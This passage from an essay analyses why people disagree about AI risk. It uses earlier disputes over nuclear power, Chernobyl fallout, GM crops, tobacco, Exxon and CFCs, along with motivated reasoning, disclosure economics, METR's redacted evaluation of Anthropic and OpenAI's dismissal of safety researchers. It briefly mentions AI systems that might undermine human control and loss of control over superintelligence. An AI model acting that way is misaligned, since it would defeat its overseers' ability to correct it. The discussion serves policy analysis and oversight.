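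Reflection may not lead people to agree. Philosophers have argued about future people for decades. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues against every person-affecting view and concludes that, other things being equal, people are required to create happy lives. Others find that conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the premises. Reflection also won't give a person with 10 years to live the same interests as someone with 60.

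Each side can also claim that people would agree with it if they thought harder. Häggström suspects that most people would angrily reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. A defender of Bostrom could reply that these people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers it paternalistic to risk their lives on that basis. His guess about how most people would react is also untested.

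### Values that nobody states

Koçak and colleagues traced only about a tenth of the root disagreements between podcast guests to values. If values matter this much, one possible explanation for the low share is that people rarely state the values that affect their decisions. Almost everyone will say that extinction would be terrible, but hardly anyone knows their own γ. A person with log utility is likely to talk about the enormous benefits of AI, which sounds like a claim about the world rather than about their values.

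People may also have reasons to keep their values to themselves. Someone willing to risk other people's children for a chance to live for centuries would find that hard to admit in public. Bostrom notes that some may want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence, and that people may adjust what they say to fit social norms.

But hidden values can't easily explain the whole dispute. People who differ only in their values should give the same probability of catastrophe, and the two sides in the eight-week debate gave very different ones.

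How much values matter depends on the size of the risk. If AI brought faster growth but not longer lives, everyone in Jones's table would go ahead at a risk of 1%, and everyone would refuse at 40%. Between about 2% and 35%, the decision depends on γ. LeCun and Yampolskiy are on opposite sides of that range, so evidence that changed either man's estimate enough could change what he should do, whatever his γ. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, which is within the range. Two researchers who both accept that figure could make opposite decisions, and reviewing the evidence for it again would not resolve their disagreement.

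## What earlier disputes over technological risk show

Much of the evidence that would settle the argument about AI does not exist yet. In several older disputes over technology, that kind of evidence eventually emerged, so we can see whose decisions it changed. Some opponents of safeguards accepted them once they learned more, while others had known about the danger for years.

### From publishing numbers to asking for advice

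Experts who managed nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards slowly learned how to talk to the public about them. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes twenty years of this work in stages. At each stage, experts believed that one more step would win people over.

| What experts thought would be enough | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | Their silence looked suspicious once people noticed the risk |
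| Tell people the numbers | Few people outside the field could interpret them |
| Explain the numbers | Explanations often buried the facts that people needed |
| Compare the risk with ones people already accept | People accept a risk for its benefits, so the comparison proved little |
| Show people that they are getting a good deal | Some people weren't |
| Treat people with respect | Courtesy could look like a way of softening up opponents |
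| Make people partners | Experts often asked too late, when people already felt wronged |

Fischhoff thought each stage built on the earlier ones, so a company that involves its neighbours still has to get its numbers right.

Calculating, publishing and explaining the risk numbers all fit the deficit model, in which experts have the facts and the public lacks them. Whether people are getting a good deal does not, because someone can understand a risk perfectly and still object to bearing it for another person's profit. Fischhoff wrote that communication should not hide a bad deal, and that it can at most achieve "fewer, but better conflicts". If it succeeds, it removes the disagreements caused by missing information, and people can argue about those caused by divergent interests.

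He also thought experts should tell people the facts that could affect their decisions, rather than everything they know. His example was an operation to clear an artery in the neck. Merz, a researcher he worked with, calculated the value of information about each possible side effect by working out how learning about it would change a rational patient's choice. Only a few of the many side effects made a practical difference. By the same standard, a long safety report from an AI company helps an official only if it includes the few findings that could change the official's decision.

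### Why nuclear power worried people who expected few deaths

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people could disagree about a risk while agreeing about the death toll. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Yet when people from the same two groups estimated how many deaths each item caused in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure.

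The experts' rankings of risks closely followed annual deaths from each hazard. Lay people also considered other characteristics, which Slovic grouped into two broad factors in *Perception of Risk* (1987). The first, dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The second covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power was near the extreme on both.

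Part of this disagreement was factual. Many lay people thought nuclear power could cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, which experts considered far less likely. But as Fischhoff pointed out, how much weight a society gives to a possible catastrophe is a matter of policy.

Experts are sometimes more worried about a risk than the public is. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power but more about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The article recommends comparing nuclear risks with others to put them in perspective. Fischhoff was warier of such comparisons, because the people making them usually want the public to accept something. He cited a manual for chemical plant managers that repeatedly warned, in capital letters, that using its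 own table of comparisons could severely damage their credibility.

Advanced AI has most of the features that Slovic associated with dread, so we should expect people to be more concerned about it than their probability estimates alone would suggest. Some evidence fits this expectation. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster was less likely than experts did, yet most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI's threat to human survival. An AI company may be right that its products have killed few people and still not reassure anyone, because people are worried about a disaster that has not happened.

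### What the sheep farmers knew

In other disputes the experts lacked facts too. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. The government said there was no danger to health, but on 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely. According to Nisbet (2026) in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, about 9,000 farms with more than 4 million sheep were affected. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

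The three-week forecast seemed reasonable because scientists assumed that the soil would lock up the caesium, as lowland clay does, and that lambs would therefore stop eating more of it. A lamb excretes half of its caesium about every 12 days, so one with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, a level that officials found in May, would then have fallen below the limit of 1,000 in about a week. But the caesium stayed mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating the grass.

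*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. The farmers saw mistakes that scientists and officials made, though Wynne does not credit them with spotting the one about the soil. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral spread on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which normally roam open land, would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner grass of the valleys until their caesium levels fell. Valley grass was so scarce that, in one farmer's words, the flocks would have reduced it to "a desert in days".

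Many of the farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination over much the same area. Scientists replied that the mix of caesium isotopes clearly showed that it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were suspicious because they remembered the secrecy over the fire and had just heard the same experts make two confident forecasts that failed. Self-interest does not explain their suspicion, because long-standing contamination would have been worse for their business than a single accident abroad.

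Some scientists earned the farmers' trust, though central government never recovered its credibility. Nisbet describes how researchers from a local institute visited the farms, talked openly about what they didn't know, and gained a reputation for plain speaking. Farmers helped the monitoring teams measure the sheep and discussed the results with them.

Wynne's case is strong evidence that experts can be ignorant of things that affect whether a safeguard works. It does not show that the public in general knows better, because these farmers were specialists in sheep and their own land. For AI, the comparable people are nurses, teachers or network engineers, who may notice AI failures in their work that a developer's tests miss, though nobody has such experience of superintelligence.

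The case also suggests that people who make confident predictions about AI may lose credibility if those predictions appear to fail. Amodei said only that the swarm of agents he warned about could appear within the period he gave, but listeners tend to forget the qualification. If no swarm has appeared by the end of that period, sceptics may discount his other warnings, as the farmers discounted what scientists told them about Sellafield.

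### Britain's debate about GM crops

In 2003 the British government tried to make the public partners, on a national scale, in deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The crops had been controversial for several years, and the "mad cow" crisis had recently damaged trust in official advice about food. The organizers called the exercise "GM Nation?", and its official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, described it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005).

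The organizers first held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had no involvement in the issue, to find out which questions the public wanted to discuss. The main debate ran for six weeks in June and July. An estimated 20,000 people attended meetings, including six large national events and more than 600 local ones, and over 36,000 filled in a questionnaire on paper or online. According to the official report, partly reprinted in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'* (2003) by the campaign site GMWatch, 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 2% would accept them in any circumstances.

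These people had chosen to take part, so they may have cared unusually strongly about the subject. To check this, the evaluators commissioned a representative survey of 1,363 people. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that the questionnaires did not fully represent British opinion, which included much ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

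The self-selected respondents who took part in the debate differed from the representative sample mainly in seeing less benefit from GM crops. Only 13% of them thought the crops could help developing countries, compared with 56% of the representative sample. Most people in both groups agreed that we know too little about the long-term health effects of GM food (93% of the self-selected respondents and 85% of the representative sample).

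The biotechnology industry claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, but the debate's chairman denied this, McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. The debate's organizers had found only three answers with identical text in a sample of 200 written answers. That check would have missed answers that campaigners had asked supporters to write in their own words, but it does not support a figure as high as 80%.

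#### What two weeks of reading did

The organizers had expected the open meetings to attract committed people, so they also recruited 77 members of the public to ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, the participants kept diaries and read official material and anything else they could find about GM crops.

As these people learned more, they became more worried about the risks and almost wholly uncertain about the long-term effects on health, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. They also became more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones. They did not want farmers to start growing the crops soon, but they preferred a delay to the permanent ban that most people in the open debate wanted.

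This counts against the deficit model, which predicts that people who learn more will move towards the official view. But the evidence is weak, because the groups were small and no comparison group spent the two weeks reading about something else. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in Nature to the organizers using the groups to check whether the open debate was representative. Survey experiments like Coppock's are much better evidence of how information changes opinion.

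The participants also lacked some of the most important evidence. A House of Commons committee complained in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) that the government had released its economic review, its scientific review and the results of its farm trials too late to inform the debate. People who studied the subject that summer could more easily learn what scientists did not know than what they knew. Wanting to wait was a reasonable and consistent response to learning about these gaps, since waiting would have let them see the results.

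The debate had little influence on policy, as many participants had suspected. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. Bayer, its owner, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

AI companies that expect the public to worry less as it learns more about AI are making the same assumption that proved wrong in 2003. The GM groups' response supports advocates who expect people to become more alarmed, but those groups also took the benefits more seriously and asked for a delay, much like the Americans who would rather slow AI than stop it. A government that held a similar debate about AI would also need to survey a random sample. It should decide beforehand what the answers could change, because the participants will want to know.

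### Companies that knew

In the dispute over smoking, cigarette makers understood the danger better than most of their customers did. In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. In January 1954 the main American companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They emphasized that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and promised to fund research.

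Some tobacco executives may have sincerely doubted the link between smoking and cancer in 1954, when the evidence was new, but sincere doubt became a weaker defence with time. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't. A Brown & Williamson document from 1969 summarised the strategy as "Doubt is our product." The historian Allan Brandt argued in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the companies used research funding and public relations to keep a scientific controversy going after the science no longer justified one.

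The tobacco companies fail the full-information test, because they had the evidence and kept selling cigarettes and denying that smoking was harmful. But they also spent money to spread doubt, which suggests that they expected the evidence to change what customers and regulators did. One actor's interests can therefore leave other people disagreeing because they lack good information. Better information did help to resolve this disagreement. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and health, compared with just over a tenth today, although taxes and smoking bans also contributed to the decline.

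#### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon's scientists predicted global warming about as well as independent scientists did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the scoring method. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent studies. Meanwhile, the company publicly emphasized the uncertainty. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that forecasts of warming rested on unproven models or sheer speculation.

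ExxonMobil replied that those who say "Exxon knew" are wrong and had misrepresented well-intended internal debates about policy as a disinformation campaign. It also quoted a New York judge who in 2019 praised its employees' diligence and rejected the state's claim that it had misled investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the future costs of climate rules, so it does not settle whether the company was candid about the science.

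Exxon's defenders have a better point about secrecy. The company's scientists published some of their projections in academic journals and took others from outside researchers, so governments could have learned much the same from public sources. Exxon differs from the tobacco companies in this respect. Its private knowledge matters mainly as evidence about its motives, because it shows that the company's public doubts did not come from ignorance.

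If AI companies behaved like these producers, their own researchers would recognize a danger first, and the companies would publicly play it down for as long as possible. Outsiders learned what the tobacco companies knew decades late, largely from leaked documents and lawsuits. Evaluators with the same access as employees could shorten that delay. But so far, the heads of the leading AI companies have warned about their product more loudly than the American government has, which is nearly the reverse of what happened with tobacco. Huang, who calls the risks overblown, fits the older pattern better, but there is no evidence that he privately believes otherwise.

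### Ozone and climate

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and to limit greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States led the effort on ozone but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the two treaties using estimates, in billions of dollars, of what each would bring the United States. The estimates come from different studies, so only the proportions within each treaty matter.

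| American action | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal cuts, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal cuts, alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto cuts, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts, alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone shielding the Earth from ultraviolet light. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to those lives. But even if it had been sixty times too high, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. Restricting CFCs was in its interest whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

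For Kyoto, the benefits would have had to be 27 times larger to match the costs. These figures are disputable because they give little weight to a climate catastrophe, and other economists expected the treaty to cost less. The benefits were low even though warming was dangerous, because Kyoto set limits only for richer countries and only for a few years. It would therefore have removed very little of the danger, which means r was small in the threshold formula. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries such as China, and Trump's remarks about AI echo that objection.

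Scientific certainty does not explain the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still investigating what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. By the time of Kyoto, an international scientific panel had reported a discernible human influence on the climate.

The economist Scott Barrett described another difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to restrict trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, the rest stood to lose markets. Richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it could escape the penalty by leaving, and Canada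 left. Barrett argues that a treaty can change what countries want to do as well as record what they have promised.

#### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy ozone. The company disputed the theory, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were endangering health by depleting ozone. It then helped lead the industry's opposition to further regulation. In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, it accepted the need for international limits.

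Three senators reminded DuPont's chief executive of the company's promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFCs. On 15 March a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

Little about DuPont's business can have changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence must explain most of the timing, but it does not explain why evidence was enough. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the Montreal Protocol already required large cuts from its competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company also expected to earn more from patented substitutes than from CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting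 the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the limits came first and pushed companies to find alternatives much faster than anyone had expected. He rejected the popular story that ready-made substitutes produced the treaty.

Both accounts are compatible with the view that the treaty and the prospect of substitutes left DuPont with less to lose by stopping, so the evidence was enough to persuade it. Exxon had comparable evidence about its own product, but oil and gas made up most of its business and it had no replacement to sell at a similar profit.

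On this measure, Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to Exxon than to DuPont, because AI models are their main business. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere could give up a dangerous line of research more easily. A rule could also create a market for safer products. If governments allowed only models that passed a demanding test, the developer with the best safety methods would profit and might lobby for the rule. Its rivals would call this self-serving, as DuPont's critics did with some reason, but the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. Countries might join an AI treaty to get access to advanced chips or large markets, just as trade restrictions encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol, although software crosses borders more easily than refrigerators do.

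### Where AI differs

Smoking, CFCs and fossil fuels caused measurable harm that built up over time. Doctors counted lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers. Scientists in Antarctica began measuring ozone in the 1950s, and anyone can now compare Exxon's warming forecasts with recorded temperatures. This evidence accumulated while there was still time to act on it. Many smokers who quit recovered much of their health, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

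A loss of control over superintelligent AI might not give this kind of warning. Researchers can count smaller incidents and test current models, but they can't compare civilizations that built superintelligence with ones that didn't. How much this matters depends on how quickly AI changes society. If the change is gradual, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, AI's harms should produce evidence that regulators can act on, as tobacco's did. But if society can't recover from the first large failure, a government that waits for evidence as good as the evidence on smoking will wait too long.

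The producers in the older disputes also did not expect to be among the victims. A tobacco executive could believe the research, quit smoking and keep selling cigarettes. An oil executive in the 1980s could expect most of the damage from warming to fall on other people, many of them not yet born. The head of an AI company can't escape human extinction, and so has a far larger personal stake in preventing it. This should make AI companies more responsive to evidence than the tobacco companies were, though a leader who fears a careless rival can still have a reason to build. This argument does not apply to smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that ruins other people's businesses, where the tobacco companies' record may be a better guide.

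DuPont's 1975 promise is perhaps the closest precedent for Anthropic's statement that it would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. DuPont kept its word, but it judged the evidence itself and took thirteen years to be convinced. The ozone layer could recover from the CFCs produced in those years.

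## How interests shape beliefs and suspicions

DuPont took thirteen years to accept the evidence against its product. Its executives may have known all along that the evidence was right, as tobacco executives did, or they may have sincerely interpreted it in the way that suited them. People who sincerely hold a convenient belief are hard to classify as either lacking information or acting on their interests. They reject a safeguard because they think the danger is small, but they think so partly because of what they stand to gain.

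### How people come to believe what suits them

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may remember past successes more readily than failures and work out a theory of why their personality suits university study. This feels to them like fair reasoning, and they don't notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, called this an "illusion of objectivity".

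However, people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. So they often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. The head of an AI company would struggle to believe that AI has stopped improving, but could much more easily believe that the company's safety research will keep up, because nobody can yet show that it won't.

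Experiments that randomly assign people an interest largely answer critics' long-standing objection to such findings, that people might reach self-serving conclusions without any motive, because those conclusions fit what they already believed. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and randomly made each student either the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff received whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file.

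Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award and earned money or course points for a close guess. Among pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle.

Both sides had the same evidence and a reason to guess accurately. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) trace the bias to how people evaluate information. In one experiment they review, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their side from the start.

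A biased reader can become more confident as mixed evidence accumulates. Suppose a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Each alarming result should double the odds and each reassuring one should halve them, but the researcher finds faults in the alarming studies and lets each raise the odds by only half. After five results of each kind, an unbiased person would still be at 10%, while the researcher would be at 2.6%. If all ten results were alarming, the researcher would reach 86%, not far below an unbiased person's 99%.

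Under the full-information test, this researcher's disagreement would count as informational, because conclusive evidence would end it. But much of the evidence about AI is mixed, like the laboratory studies that left Anthropic unsure how much its models would help someone make a biological weapon. More mixed evidence could make both motivated sceptics of AI risk and motivated advocates of caution more certain, because each side finds the faults in studies that contradict its view.

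### When people judge more carefully

Kunda reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and in one study they predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. But when researchers told them about this requirement only after they had seen the evidence, it made no difference, even though they had not yet given their judgements. An AI company is therefore likely to read its test results more carefully if it knows in advance that outsiders will check its reasoning.

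In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people tend to shift towards their audience's view when they know it, and think more self-critically when they don't. Being accountable to investors keen on growth could therefore strengthen a chief executive's bias.

A personal stake in avoiding catastrophe may improve people's judgment of the risk less than one would hope. The experiments that Kunda reviewed made mistakes more serious without making either answer more attractive. By contrast, an AI developer who would die in a catastrophe has a powerful reason to be accurate, but also a powerful reason to hope that the risk is low, since otherwise their work is endangering their own children. Wanting to be accurate also helps only people who have a good method for assessing the risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra,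 2026) says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

Babcock and colleagues reduced the bias by asking half of their students to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award. Among these students, the average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 96% of the pairs settled. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune.

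This suggests that asking a company to publish the best case against its own safety claims might achieve more than accusing it of bias. But it might not achieve much in the wider dispute over AI. Participants in the eight-week debate had to summarize each other's views and still disagreed, perhaps because they started from different assumptions. Also, students who underestimate a weakness in a lawsuit have the relevant facts in front of them, while people arguing about AI may not.

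### Who joins and who leaves

The staff of an AI company can hold convenient beliefs even if every one of them reasons well. Suppose 500 engineers are qualified to build advanced AI, and 100 each put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, for an average of about 17%. If everyone at 20% or above refuses to do the work, the average among the remaining 300 is about 5%. The company's employees would then be sincere, knowledgeable people who mostly agree, and they might take that agreement as a sign that they are right.

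Resignations have the same effect. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the risk, the average level of worry among its staff presumably fell a little. Founders also select themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse* describes how, when many people could each take a risky step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who most underestimates the harm, even if none of them has a selfish motive.

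But some people join AI companies because they fear the technology and want to make it safer. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had not left their companies. In Field's survey, respondents from industry agreed only slightly more than academics that people overstate the catastrophic risks, although the sample was too small to show much. Selection probably makes AI company employees less worried as a group than they would otherwise be, but nobody has measured by how much.

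Someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to work for a group that campaigns against extinction, so agreement inside such a group is also weak evidence. Cotra wants scientists from outside the companies to help set safety standards, partly because they would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else but would gain much less than company employees from faster AI development.

### What an interested party's word is worth

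Officials who listen to an AI company have to consider that it may be biased or insincere. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make freely and a listener can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

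Suppose the danger from a new model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the figure. The government wants a safeguard as strong as the danger, while the company wants one 10 points weaker. The company can't credibly report the exact figure. If the government believed the company's reports, a company that knew the danger was 60 would report 50 to get a safeguard of 50. A government that expected this would add 10, and the company would then report 40.

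At best, the company can send a vague message. It calls the danger "high" if it is above 70 and "low" otherwise, and the government sets the safeguard at the average of the range, 85 or 35. A company that sees a danger of exactly 70 wants a safeguard of 60, which is equally far from both. It prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above, so the government can believe the message. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

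| What the listener thinks the company wants | Estimate after "low" | Estimate after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard 10 points weaker than the danger justifies | 35 | 85 |
| A safeguard 10 points stronger | 15 | 65 |
| A safeguard at least 25 points weaker or stronger | 50 | 50 |

The listener starts with an estimate of 50. If the company wants weak safeguards, an alarm raises the estimate by 35 points and reassurance lowers it by only 15. If the company wants strong safeguards, perhaps because they would burden its smaller rivals, an alarm raises the estimate by only 15 points and reassurance lowers it by 35. An advocate and a sceptic can hear the same warning from Amodei, both reason correctly, and give it very different weight because they disagree about what he wants.

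Evidence that the listener can verify is more useful than talk. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and showed that buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose a safety test can show a risk of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, each equally likely, and the company wants to look safe. If no company ever published its result, the public would assume the average, 9%. Companies with results of 1% or 5% would therefore publish. Silence would then mean 10% or 20%, an average of 15%, so a company with a result of 10% would publish too. Only companies with a result of 20% would stay silent, and the public would infer that result from their silence.

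The conclusion is weaker if some companies have an innocent reason for silence. If half of them had to keep their results secret whatever the test showed, a company with a result of 20% could hide among them, and the public's best estimate for a silent company would be about 11%.

### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

Anthropic let staff from METR work inside the company for eleven weeks, until late October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer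 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it used this right on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The company explained that it had taken out confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), regretted that they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

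Milgrom's argument applies only partly here. METR had seen the missing evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, so the redactions did not hide the overall verdict. It could also reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any findings depended on it. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about which was right. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that readers of such reports should be able to form their own views. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

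In Milgrom's model, everyone agrees which results would be bad news, but for Anthropic this isn't clear. Proof that AI was rapidly speeding up the company's research might alarm a regulator but please an investor, and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, because competitors would most like to know the details of how to speed up AI research. The company has been more open on other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. However, that review drew only on an internal report, so it contained fewer secrets. Earlier in the year, four companies including Anthropic gave METR access to their best internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*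 (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

Still, a company that cared only about keeping its lead would have made the same redactions as one that feared speeding up a dangerous race, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress demand the full report. If legislators kept the report secret, they could examine the evidence without exposing it to competitors.

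Anthropic's wording in August is better evidence of a slant. In the public version of its risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its safety policy's threshold applies. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

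The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't a lie. It left out the most important doubt. We would expect that from people who sincerely preferred one reading of closely balanced evidence, although people also drop qualifications to be brief. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic kept giving METR access after that criticism, although a company intent on hiding its weaknesses would have had good reason to stop.

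### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff will tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

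Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models remain possible to monitor. In their letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but was not more specific about the reasons, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

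Outsiders can't verify either account, and both sides have an interest in being believed. OpenAI's silence about the details counts against it by Milgrom's reasoning, but employers often say little about dismissals for legal reasons, and explaining which secrets someone shared can mean repeating them. Dismissed employees would rather lose a job over a principle than over carelessness. Both accounts could also be largely true. If the three broke a rule while telling an evaluator something important, the real dispute is whether the rule was good.

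Whoever is right, the dismissals could affect what outsiders learn. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If their colleagues now tell evaluators less, both advocates and sceptics will have less evidence, and a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff will be less reassuring.

### How advocates misjudge their opponents

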